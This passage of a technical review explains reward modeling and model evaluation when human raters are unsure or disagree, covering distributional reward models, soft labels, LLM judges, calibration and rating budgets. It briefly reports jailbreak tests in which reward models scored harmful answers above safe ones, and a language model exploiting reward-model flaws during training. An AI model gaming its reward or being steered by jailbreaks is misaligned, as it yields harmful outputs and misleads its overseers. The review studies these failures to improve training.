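If the rater saw only a slight difference, m is 0 and the loss is unchanged. If the rater called A much better, m might be 1. A score gap of 1 then gives A only a 50% predicted chance of being preferred, so training pushes the scores further apart. Meta used such margins for its Llama 2 chatbots. *Llama 2* (2023) reports that the margins tended to split the reward scores into two clusters, especially when the margins were large. *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback* (2021) uses a finer version for robots, in which people move a slider to show how strongly they prefer one path to another.

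Margins help less when raters are divided. If 70% say A is much better and 30% say B is much better, the large margins pull the reward model in opposite directions, and it still learns a single compromise score.

Developers can also give ambiguous pairs less weight, or weight raters by their consistency, as Ghafouri and colleagues propose. A lower weight on a whole pair doesn't change the best gap for that pair, but a real reward model uses the same parameters for all pairs, so the clear pairs influence them more. Weighting raters can change the best gap, because it becomes the log-odds of the weighted share of raters who pick A. If three raters pick A and a fourth, who counts half as much as each of the others, picks B, the best gap rises from 1.10 to 1.79.

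Finally, developers can add context, as Judgment Sieve does for ambiguous comments. They then need to give the reward model that context too. Otherwise, the added context becomes what Siththaranjan and colleagues call hidden context, which is anything that affects raters' choices but is missing from the reward model's input.

### If raters disagree

Ties and low weights handle firm disagreement poorly because they record strong views as indifference. One alternative is to train a separate reward model for each group or person. In the 70/30 example, a model for each side would recover gaps of +2 and −2, and each user could get the answer they prefer.

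This works only if the developer can tell which raters belong together. Demographic groups may not match the division. If 70% of younger raters and 70% of older raters prefer A, a model for each age group learns the same gap of 0.63 as before. Training a separate model for each rater avoids grouping but requires enough data from each person. Suppose every rater has the same true gap of 0.63 and judges 20 similar pairs. The share of a rater's choices that match the majority preference would typically range from about 54% to 76% by chance alone, and the individual models would fit some of that noise as if it were taste.

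When a product needs one answer for everyone, such as whether a chatbot should refuse a request, someone has to choose whose view counts. A developer could follow the majority or, as Zhang and colleagues mention, have the chatbot refuse whenever any rater thinks it should. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) applies social choice theory, the study of how to combine individual preferences, to such decisions. It notes that voting rules beyond a simple plurality often require more detailed preferences than raters usually give. Using the standard loss also means choosing a voting rule, Borda count, even if nobody chose it deliberately.

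A reward model can also represent disagreement as a distribution of rewards for each answer. Developers can then flag disputed answers or avoid those with a high chance of a very low reward.

### Distributional preference learning

Siththaranjan and colleagues introduced two reward models of this kind. One predicts a mean μ and a standard deviation s for each answer. It gives the probability that A beats B as

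P(A beats B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(s_A² + s_B²)),

which is Thurstone's model with a different spread for each answer. The other predicts probabilities for a fixed set of reward levels.

They tested both on a dataset in which half the comparisons came from raters who chose the more helpful answer and half from raters who chose the less harmful one. The reward models had no information about which criterion each rater had used. The researchers calculated r², the share of variation in rewards that the text of the answers accounts for. For the mean-and-variance model, r² was 0.89 on the helpfulness data and 0.77 on the harmlessness data but 0.53 on the two combined, so the method detected the conflict between the two criteria.

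They also tested jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. For each one, they checked whether the reward model scored a harmful answer higher than a safe one. The "cautious" versions below score an answer by the 1st percentile of its predicted rewards, which is close to the worst case.

| Trained on the combined data | Preferred the harmful answer | Accuracy on helpfulness |
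|---|---|---|
| Standard reward model | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and variance | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and variance, cautious | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Fixed levels | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Fixed levels, cautious | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Predicting a distribution did not help by itself. Both new models preferred harmful answers more often than the standard one until the researchers used the cautious scores.

This method deliberately merges ambiguity and disagreement. Siththaranjan and colleagues count differences between raters, random errors and conflicting instructions as forms of hidden context, and all of them contribute to the same spread. The conflict they detected also came from asking two different questions, so it doesn't show that the method would find disagreement among people who answer the same one.

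### Learning from how strongly raters disagree

Zhang and colleagues first tested whether standard reward models give smaller score gaps to divergent pairs. They trained models from Llama-3-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters, and tested them on 500 new pairs per dataset. One type of model predicted HelpSteer2's scores directly. When trained on combined labels, it gave average gaps of 1.57 points for pairs on which raters agreed, 1.22 for divergent pairs, 1.34 for pairs with strong preferences on both sides, and 0.86 for pairs that most raters called a tie.

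Their own method also predicts a mean and a variance, but it learns from the strength of each preference. The difference between two rewards follows a normal distribution. A difference within 0.5 of zero counts as a tie, one from 0.5 to 1.5 as a slight preference, and anything larger as a strong preference. Suppose the average difference is 0.5 in favour of A. With a standard deviation of 0.5, about 2% of raters should strongly prefer A and almost none should strongly prefer B. With a standard deviation of 2.5, those shares rise to 34% and 21%. These cases resemble the mild consensus and the split, so the strength labels provide information that choices alone do not.

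The table shows how often each model predicted individual raters' preferences and how well it detected divergent pairs. The detection score is the probability that a model ranks a random divergent pair as more disputed than a random agreed pair, so random guessing would score 0.5.

| Reward model | MultiPref accuracy | MultiPref detection | HelpSteer2 accuracy | HelpSteer2 detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
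| Bradley–Terry, majority labels | 0.663 | 0.458 | 0.683 | 0.482 |
| Bradley–Terry, every rater's label | 0.648 | 0.438 | 0.678 | 0.489 |
| Earlier mean-and-variance method | 0.533 | 0.549 | 0.574 | 0.573 |
| Mean and variance with strengths | 0.664 | 0.615 | 0.684 | 0.582 |
| Distribution over scores 1 to 5 | – | – | 0.659 | 0.648 |

Training on every rater's label, which amounts to using soft labels, did not help the models detect divided pairs, even though it should shrink the gaps for those pairs. The formula describes a pair whose votes the model was trained on, but here the models had to predict from the text whether raters would split, which is hard. Soft labels also made the MultiPref model less certain about pairs on which raters agreed, lowering the average probability it gave to its preferred answer from 0.79 to 0.67.

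The best detection scores, 0.615 and 0.648, are better than chance but too low to identify disputed pairs reliably. The method also gives each answer only one variance. An unsure rater who calls an answer "much better" has the same effect on that variance as a rater with a firm view, so the method only partly separates ambiguity from disagreement.

### Fixing the scale of the spread

Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, identify a further problem with learning a mean and a variance from bare choices. If every mean and every standard deviation doubles, all the predicted probabilities stay the same, so the data can't determine how large the spread is. (Siththaranjan and colleagues' r² avoids this problem because it is a ratio.)

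Fang and colleagues solve it with two anchors, which here are quality thresholds. Suppose the thresholds are −1 and 1. An answer that passes the lower one 84% of the time and the upper one 16% of the time must have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of about 1. With 69% and 31%, the mean is still 0 but the standard deviation is about 2. They proved that two thresholds are always enough under this model.

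They trained reward models on four datasets with split votes. After training on MultiPref, a standard model based on Llama-3.2-3B chose the right answer 71.7% of the time on RewardBench, a test for reward models. Predicting a variance without anchors raised this to 73.2%, and the versions with anchors reached 78.4% to 82.1%. On a second test, PPE-P, the standard model scored 59.3%, better than at least one anchored version, which scored 58.2%.

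The anchor labels came from other AI models, not from the raters. The anchored models therefore learned from judgments that weren't in the standard models' training data, which could explain much of the gain. Because AI models produced them, the anchors also contain no information about how people differ. The predicted variance still doesn't distinguish raters who are unsure from raters who disagree with each other, although its scale now has a meaning.

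### Uncertainty-aware methods from 2026

Other recent methods focus on the reward model's own uncertainty. *RewardUQ* compares four ways to put upper and lower bounds on a reward, mostly by training several versions of a model and measuring how much their scores differ. None was consistently best, and the choice of starting model mattered more than the method. Starting models that had already had reward training usually gave better results.

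*RewardUQ* treats all variation in the labels as random noise, so with enough comparisons its bounds would converge on a gap of 0.63 both for the divided raters and for those who lean slightly toward A. It therefore does not distinguish ambiguity from disagreement, and its measure of uncertainty includes neither.

Singha does include differences between raters. The method reduces the value of an action when several value estimates disagree or when raters' scores vary:

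adjusted value = μ / (1 + λ(0.5 s_m + 0.5 s_h)),

where μ is the average estimated value, s_m is the standard deviation of the estimates, s_h is that of the raters' scores and λ sets the strength of the discount. If μ is 10, s_m is 0, s_h is 2 and λ is 5, the value falls to 1.67.

In a simulated grid with traps that gave misleading rewards, the method reduced visits to the traps by 93.6%, from 4,290 to 274. Of the three simulated raters, one gave steady scores, one consistently scored the traps as moderately attractive, and one scored them erratically. Singha designed the raters to disagree about exactly the places the agent should avoid, but real raters may disagree just as much about something harmless, such as a joke.

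The second simulated rater has a stable view and the third is inconsistent, but the formula combines them in one standard deviation. The formula would also discount an answer that most people love and a minority dislikes, which could favour bland answers that nobody dislikes.

*AERO* (Singhal, Huang and Fayek, 2026) uses uncertainty to decide which labels to request. For each prompt, several reward models vote on the best of 20 answers. The system requests an outside label if the votes are scattered and uses the reward models' own prediction if they mostly agree. It also discards pairs as intrinsically ambiguous when the predicted preference is too close to even, roughly between 29% and 71%.

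AERO therefore separates uncertainty in its reward models from preferences that are close to even. It doesn't separate ambiguity from rater disagreement among the near-even pairs, and it would discard the 65% example in either case. The experiments couldn't test whether that distinction matters, because the outside labels came from a fixed reward model that gives each pair one definite label and never changes it.

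With one of the three language models tested, AERO used 31,500 outside labels, compared with 45,300 for the closest competing method, and scored slightly higher on an instruction-following test (15.3% against 14.2%). Most of the gain came from requesting labels where the reward models disagreed, and only a little came from discarding the near-even pairs.

### No reward model trained on ranges

No published reward model appears to have been trained on range ratings, although ranges would supply the missing information. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) compares six kinds of feedback, but each rating is a single number from 1 to 10. *Interactive Multi-Objective Probabilistic Preference Learning with Soft and Hard Bounds* (2025) asks people for two bounds on a goal, such as the least acceptable and the preferred level of realism in an image, rather than on a particular item.

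In *Z-Reward* (2026), raters score generated images while consulting a shared, growing guidance document and comparing images made from the same prompt. The reward model then predicts probabilities for several neighbouring scores. These probabilities describe the model's uncertainty, not a spread that the raters reported.

A reward model for range ratings could predict each item's average midpoint, the variance within raters' ranges, and the variance between their midpoints. These two variances distinguished comments A and B earlier. Training on these targets would be straightforward, but nobody has shown that the model would predict them well for new items or that using it would produce a better language model.

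### The case for cheap labels

There are good reasons to doubt that collecting several choices per pair to make soft labels is worth the effort. The loss for a soft label is the average of the losses for the individual choices behind it. A developer with a budget for 4,000 choices could collect four for each of 1,000 pairs or one for each of 4,000 pairs. Training on either dataset pushes the model towards the same log-odds, and the second dataset covers four times as many pairs. By learning from similar pairs, a reward model can estimate how people divide on a pair without seeing two votes on it.

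*Judging with Confidence* (2025) trained language models to predict what share of people would prefer an answer. Reinforcement learning on single yes-or-no labels used the labels more efficiently than ordinary fine-tuning on probabilities. One version penalised the squared difference between the prediction and each label. If 65% of people choose A, a prediction of 65% has the lowest average penalty, even though every label is 0 or 1. The comparison changed both the labels and the training method, so the labels may not explain all of the improvement.

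Random errors also do limited damage. If raters would pick A 88% of the time but answer a fifth of the questions at random, the share falls to 80% and the fitted gap shrinks from 2 to 1.4, but the order of the answers stays the same. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved more generally that if the noise has the same well-behaved distribution for every answer, the standard method ranks answers by their average benefit. But averaging does not remove errors that depend on the answer. If tired raters skip the ends of long answers, collecting more labels will not correct the bias.

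The benefits of soft labels are also mixed. In Fang and colleagues' experiments, reward models trained on MultiPref scored higher on RewardBench with majority labels than with soft labels (75.9% against 71.7%), but soft labels scored higher on HelpSteer3, another of the four datasets (79.4% against 77.7%). Soft labels did better when the researchers used the MultiPref reward models to train a language model. With majority labels, quality soon declined because the language model learned to exploit flaws in the reward model. A stronger reward model, rather than human raters, judged the quality.

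Studies of classifiers have had similar results. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) found that soft labels did not significantly improve predictions for disputed posts about hate speech. On posts at the boundary between hateful and merely offensive, soft labels scored 0.605 and majority labels 0.595. Soft labels did make the classifier less confident when it was wrong. In *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026), a study of sexism in Arabic comments, soft labels brought predictions closer to the raters' judgments on contested comments but moved them further away on unanimous ones.

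Label smoothing may provide part of any benefit of soft labels without extra raters. It moves every label slightly towards 0.5. Replacing each 1 with 0.9, for example, stops the fitted gap between two responses' rewards from growing beyond 2.2. This makes the model less overconfident, but it treats clear and disputed pairs alike. *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (2026) points out that research on soft labels lacks a comparison with label smoothing.

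Some tasks need no human ratings. *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), a survey of reward methods, describes rewards that come directly from tools or stored knowledge, such as a program that tests whether code works. The survey also covers direct preference optimization, which trains the language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. Ambiguous and disputed labels still affect this method, because it uses the same kind of choices and the same loss as reward model training.

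Developers who use checkable rewards can save their raters for questions without a correct answer. But those are often questions of tone, length or offensiveness, where raters are most likely to differ. One choice from each rater can show that 65% of people would choose answer A, which is enough if the developer wants to follow the majority. To learn whether the other 35% would mind getting A, the developer has to ask each rater for more than one choice, or at least for the strength of each preference.

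## Evaluating models when raters differ

Developers also use human ratings to test models, and most tests reduce the ratings of each item to one majority label. This hides how divided the raters were, and requiring raters to choose a single answer also hides which other answers they would have accepted. An evaluator who relies on such labels can pick the wrong automated judge. Rankings of a few models are less affected, because many differences on single items cancel out in the averages.

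### The majority label as an answer key

To test a toxicity filter, developers have several raters label each comment and take the majority answer as its "gold label". The filter's accuracy is the share of comments on which it matches that label. Automated judges are language models that rate another model's answers in place of people. Evaluators usually test a judge the same way before they rely on it, by checking how often it matches the gold labels.

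When a model is scored against the majority label, a three-to-two vote counts as much as a unanimous one. A toxicity filter loses one point for passing a comment that all five raters called toxic, and it also loses one point for agreeing with two raters against the other three.

The majority label from a small panel also depends partly on which raters happen to be chosen. If 60% of people would call a comment toxic, at least three of five random raters will do so 68% of the time. In the other 32% of cases, the gold label is "not toxic", and a filter that predicts the majority view is marked wrong. With 100 raters, the gold label would match the majority view about 97% of the time, but it would still leave out the 40% who disagree.

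### Response sets and forced choice

Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, argue that information already goes missing when each rater has to pick one option from their response set, which may contain several. An earlier version of the paper, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (2025), describes how response sets turn into recorded labels:

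1. Each rater has a stable response set, which contains the options they would consistently endorse when working carefully. The list θ gives the share of raters with each set.
2. Rater error distorts these sets. The matrix E gives the probability that a rater with one stable set reports another.
3. Forced choice reduces each reported set to one option. The matrix F gives the probability of each pick.

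The recorded distribution of labels is then

O = F(Eθ).

Suppose the options are "toxic" and "not toxic". When raters work carefully, 30% accept only "toxic", 30% accept only "not toxic" and 40% accept both. If a quarter of those who would accept both overlook "not toxic", then 40% report only "toxic", 30% report only "not toxic" and 30% report both. If two thirds of the raters who report both then pick "toxic", the final vote is 60% to 40% and the gold label is "toxic", although 70% of careful raters would have accepted "not toxic".

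Guerdan and colleagues prove that even without rater error, nobody can work back from O to θ unless the task is fully specified, which means that every possible response set has its own option. In the toxicity example, the three shares add up to 100%, which leaves two unknowns, and the vote supplies only one number. Two very different groups of raters can therefore produce the same even vote:

| | Half accept only "toxic", half only "not toxic" | Everyone accepts both and picks evenly |
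|---|---|---|
| Pick "toxic" when forced | 50% | 50% |
| Accept "toxic" | 50% | 100% |
| Accept "not toxic" | 50% | 100% |
| Accept only "toxic" | 50% | 0% |

The first group disagrees, as the raters of comment B did, while the second finds the comment ambiguous, as with comment A. Response sets distinguish disagreement from ambiguity for categories, as range ratings do for a continuous scale.

An evaluator can also fully specify the task by adding a "maybe" option and telling raters to choose it whenever both answers seem reasonable. This adds almost no work, but it relies on raters following the instruction, and they already differ in how readily they call a tie.

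Even when the response sets are known, a platform still has to choose a rule for removing comments. In the experiments, a filter removes a comment if a large enough share of people would accept "toxic". With a cutoff of 60%, it keeps the disputed comment and removes the ambiguous one. A platform that wants to remove only clear cases might instead count the people who accept nothing but "toxic". With a cutoff of 40%, that rule would remove the disputed comment and keep the ambiguous one.

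### Choosing an automated judge

Two judges can pick the same labels for different reasons, and two judges that accept the same labels can still pick different ones. Suppose every rater finds a comment ambiguous and picks each label half the time. Judge 1 accepts only "toxic" on half its attempts and only "not toxic" on the rest. Judge 2 always accepts both labels, but picks "not toxic" 80% of the time when it must choose one.

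| | People | Judge 1 | Judge 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick "toxic" when forced | 50% | 50% | 20% |
| Accept "toxic" | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| Remove the comment (60% cutoff) | Yes | No | Yes |

A comparison of forced choices favours judge 1, which matches people's votes perfectly. Judge 2 makes the same removal decision as people.

Guerdan and colleagues looked for such reversals in 11 rating tasks with nine commercial language models as judges. The tasks covered toxicity, the relevance and factual consistency of text, and whether one sentence follows from another. They used various measures of agreement with human ratings to pick the best judge, then checked how well that judge filtered content and estimated how common a property was. Judges picked by the standard forced-choice approach performed up to 31% worse than judges picked using response sets. The paper's first version reported a 34%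 gap, based on five models and one toxicity dataset. Both figures are worst cases, and on some tasks the usual measures picked the best judge.

One of the larger errors came from a task about the fluency of summaries. GPT-3.5 Turbo matched people's forced choices best by one measure, but its estimate of the share of summaries that were fluent was 28 percentage points further off than Claude 3.5 Sonnet's.

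The existing datasets contained only forced choices, so the researchers had to simulate people's response sets. They assumed that some fraction β of the raters who picked the negative option would also have accepted the positive one. If 40% of raters pick "toxic" and β is 0.3, then 0.40 + 0.60 × 0.3 = 58% would accept "toxic", which moves the comment above a 50% cutoff. The researchers took their range for β from the judges, which had answered in both formats. For fluency, the values ranged from 0.1 to 0.53.

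The experiments show how badly forced choice can mislead if people resolve their doubts in this way, but not how often people do so. The researchers also defined good filtering and good estimates in terms of response sets, which favors measures based on them. A platform with a different removal rule might see smaller gaps.

Evaluators may not need to collect response sets for a whole dataset. Guerdan and colleagues estimated F from 100 paired ratings, each with a forced choice and a response set, and used it to convert the remaining forced choices. The judges they picked this way were almost as good as those picked with complete response sets. With real raters, the conversion would work less well if people resolve their doubts differently from one item to the next.

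If only forced choices are available, the researchers recommend comparing the judge with the full vote instead of the majority label. The measure that did best was

KL divergence = Σ h log(h / j),

where h is the share of people who picked an option, j is the judge's share, and the sum runs over the options. It becomes very large when a judge almost never picks an option that many people chose. Its results stayed close to those of the response-set measures until β reached about 0.2 to 0.3.

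### Crowdworkers and experts

The answer key also depends on who the raters are. *Whose Gold?* (August 2026) examines the 10,461 comparisons in MultiPref, which involve six models. Two crowdworkers and two screened experts judged each comparison. The two experts disagreed on 50.1% of them, so about half the data has no expert majority without a tie-breaking rule.

The main analysis avoids choosing a tie-breaking rule by using only the 2,885 comparisons on which the crowdworkers agreed with each other and the experts agreed with each other. The two groups gave different labels on 23.6% of these and named opposite winners on 9.2%. The paper presents 9.2% as a minimum because these were the easier comparisons. But across the full dataset, the rate of opposite winners ranged from 2.5% to 29.8% depending on the tie-breaking rule, and was lowest when every split pair counted as a tie.

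Experts and crowdworkers can pick opposite winners by chance even when the two groups have the same preferences. Suppose 80% of each group prefers answer A to answer B, with no ties. Two raters from the same group both pick A 64% of the time and both pick B 4% of the time. When the raters within each pair agree, the two pairs pick opposite winners about 11% of the time. With only two raters per group, chance could account for much of the 9.2%.

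Despite these differences, the six models rank in the same order under expert labels and crowd labels. A model's rank depends on its average result over thousands of comparisons, and many of the differences cancel out in that average.

However, six models are too few to show that rankings stay the same when the raters change. Switching from experts to crowdworkers typically shifted a model's win rate by 1.9 percentage points and the gap between two models by 2.6. Two neighbouring models were 0.8 points apart, so they had a 38% chance of swapping places. The estimated chance that at least one model would change rank was 28% for six models, 86% for ten and more than 99.9% for twenty. These estimates assume that the models are evenly spaced over the same range of win rates and that their shifts are independent. If the top two models are one point apart, a swap may matter little to someone choosing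 between them, but it changes which one can be advertised as first.

Automated judges may also match one group better than the other. Three open-weight judges agreed with the crowd labels 3.7 to 6.9 percentage points more often than with the expert labels. The cause is unclear, but one untested possibility is that models learn crowd preferences in training. Label noise doesn't explain the gap, because noise would have made it largest for the most consistent judges, and it was smallest for them. Answer order had a larger effect, since swapping the answers reversed the judges' preferences on 24% to 45% of comparisons. An agreement rate is therefore hard to interpret unless the evaluator tests both orders and reports who the human raters were.

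### Matching a model's confidence to human uncertainty

A model can pick the majority label and still assign it far too high a probability. Evaluators call a model calibrated if its probabilities match how often its answers are right, which is a different sense of the word than in "calibrated ratings". They usually group predictions by confidence, then compare the average confidence in each group with the share of correct answers.

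Averaging over a bin can hide large errors on individual items. Suppose a filter gives two comments an 80% probability of being toxic. Everyone would call the first comment toxic, but only 60% of people would call the second one toxic. The average of those two shares is 80%, so the filter looks perfectly calibrated, even though it is 20 points off on each comment. If the aim is to match human uncertainty, the model's probability for each item should match the share of people who would give that label.

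Checking each item takes many ratings. ChaosNLI, a dataset built for this purpose, has 100 labels for each pair of sentences, saying whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Jiang, Liu and Van Durme (2024), in *Addressing the Binning Problem in Calibration Assessment through Scalar Annotations*, tested a cheaper method that needs only two or three slider ratings per pair. Raters use the slider to show how likely the second sentence is to be true, given the first. The researchers convert the model's three probabilities to the same scale:

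score = 1 × P(follows) + 0.2 × P(neither) + 0 × P(contradicts).

A model that assigns probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% to the three labels gets a score of 0.66. If the raters' average is 0.50, the model's error on that pair is 0.16.

Jiang and colleagues evaluated five models, including one with an untrained classifier for comparison, against both the slider ratings and the 100 labels. Both ranked the models in the same order. On another dataset, about indirect answers to yes-or-no questions, the slider ratings also gave a consistent order, but bins did not. Using 5 bins made a BERT model look better calibrated than a larger GPT-Neo model, while using 100 made it look worse. Raters for that dataset could see the items they had already placed just below and just above the current one, much as in Goldilocks.

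A single number also loses information. A model that gives "neither" 100% gets a score of 0.2, and so does a model that gives "follows" 20% and "contradicts" 80%. Jiang and colleagues found that people in their data rarely split between "follows" and "contradicts", so the problem may be minor for sentence pairs. It could be serious for toxicity, where raters can be sure of opposite answers. Comments A and B both have an average of 0.50, so a model that predicts 0.50 would appear to match human uncertainty on both.

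A large error on the slider ratings proves that a model is miscalibrated, but a small error doesn't prove that it is calibrated. The real error can also be well above the guaranteed minimum. For the best model, Jiang and colleagues converted the 100 labels to the single-number scale and found a guaranteed minimum of 8.4 points. The actual error was 14.4 points when they compared all three probabilities with the labels directly.

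*How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) compares panels of automated judges with the full distribution of human labels and measures how much the judges' remaining errors differ from each other. This matters because averaging many judges cannot remove an error they all share. Guerdan and colleagues' theorem implies that even a model that perfectly matches people's forced choices may not accept the same answers as people do.

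### Labels between two levels

*AcuityBench* (Linzmayer, Lin and colleagues, May 2026) tests whether language models can tell how urgently a person needs medical care. The four levels are monitoring at home, seeing a doctor within weeks, seeing one within 24 to 48 hours, and going to the emergency department now. Physicians could also express some of their doubt directly by choosing a label between two neighbouring levels if both were defensible.

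Twenty emergency physicians took part, and five judged each case that needed new labels. The researchers measured the distance between the physicians' answers, counting a label between two levels as an endorsement of both. They put the 450 cases with enough agreement in a consensus group and called the other 217 ambiguous. Adding 247 cases with usable labels from earlier datasets brought the consensus group to 697 and the benchmark to 914.

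"Ambiguous" here mostly means that physicians disagreed. If all five choose the label between "within weeks" and "within 24 to 48 hours", the case joins the consensus group. The 170 in-between cases in that group come closer to item ambiguity. A case would count as ambiguous if two physicians firmly chose home monitoring and three firmly chose the emergency department, even though no physician was in doubt.

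On the 527 consensus cases with a single correct level, the 12 models tested chose that level between 53.3% and 85.3% of the time. On the 217 ambiguous cases, no model closely matched the spread of the physicians' answers, and the models' answers were generally more concentrated.

The models may be overconfident, but the answer format could also explain some of the difference. Each model had to pick one of the four levels, while physicians could choose a label in between. A model that rates two levels as equally defensible may still pick the more urgent one every time, which would look like certainty. The researchers asked each model five times per case and measured how much its answers varied, but this may not be the same as its uncertainty. Letting the models use the in-between labels would make the comparison fairer.

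The benchmark also uses an automated judge, GPT-4.1, to classify the level of urgency a conversational answer conveys. Two of the researchers labelled 132 such answers and agreed with each other on 73.3%. The judge's labels matched the human labels on 74.8% to 83.8%. Even the low end of that range is about as high as the agreement between the two researchers, which is the baseline for interpreting it.

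### More raters or more items

An evaluator who can afford 1,000 ratings could collect one for each of 1,000 items or ten for each of 100. The better choice depends on what the evaluator wants to measure. If the result is an average over items, such as the difference between two systems' mean scores, its error variance is roughly

V_items / N + V_raters / (N × K),

where N is the number of items and K is the number of raters per item. V_items is the variance of the true difference from item to item, and V_raters is the variance between ratings of the same item. With a fixed budget, N × K is constant, so only the first term changes, and it shrinks as N grows. If both variances are 0.04, the standard error is 0.009 for 1,000 items rated once and 0.021 for 100 items rated ten times.

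*Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) found the same pattern in practice. As with training data, rating new items was more useful than rating the same items again. Rankings of systems were consistently more stable when raters judged a set of documents once than when they judged half as many documents twice.

The formula doesn't apply if the evaluator wants to know how people divide on each item. One rating per item always makes people look unanimous. If people are evenly split on an item, the standard error of the estimated share on each side is about 22 percentage points with five raters and 5 points with 100. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) examined seven datasets and found that as many as 100 ratings per item could make comparisons between models more reproducible on the same budget.

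*Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026) accounts for the fact that the same person usually rates many items, which earlier simulations had ignored. A strict rater affects every item they rate, so the ratings contain less information than the same number of independent ratings would. The researchers simulated a model that answers as people do and a worse one with 30% of its answers randomly altered, then looked for the smallest budget at which a statistical test could tell the two apart.

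Their data included social media comments rated for toxicity in batches of 20, with the same people rating every comment in a batch, and 350 chatbot conversations that 123 people all rated for safety. They compared majority labels in one analysis and the shares of raters who chose each label in another. The table gives the number of items and the number of raters per item.

| Data and measure | Ignoring who gave each rating | Tracking raters across items |
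|---|---|---|
| Toxicity, majority labels | 500 × 1 | 2,500 × 1 |
| Toxicity, shares | about 56 × 9 | 50 × 20 |
| Safety, majority labels | 125 × 40 | 125 × 40 |
| Safety, shares | 25 × 40 | 10 × 100 |

Tracking raters raised the budget for majority labels on the toxicity data from 500 ratings to 2,500. The simulation included only a few budget sizes, so the true increase could be smaller or larger than fivefold. The safety budgets stayed the same, but the evidence at those budgets weakened.

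Pandita and colleagues recommend that evaluators seriously consider using more raters per item. Their results support this for shares, where the best designs had 20 to 100 raters per item once the simulation tracked raters. The results for majority labels are mixed, since 40 raters worked best for safety but one worked best for toxicity.

Statistical significance is also not enough to make a test set good. Ten conversations can't cover the range of things people ask a chatbot, however many raters judge them. The simulated flaw was random noise, which can show up on any item, but a real model may fail only on certain topics or dialects. An evaluator needs many items to find such failures.

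Zhang and Çöltekin suggest compromising by using more raters for items likely to divide opinion and fewer for items with strong consensus. However, their predictions from text are too weak to identify these items reliably. A team could instead collect three ratings per item and add more where these differ, but it would miss about 37% of items that divide people 70 to 30, because three random raters would all agree on them.

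Adding raters also doesn't explain an even vote, so the evaluator could spend part of the budget on collecting response sets.
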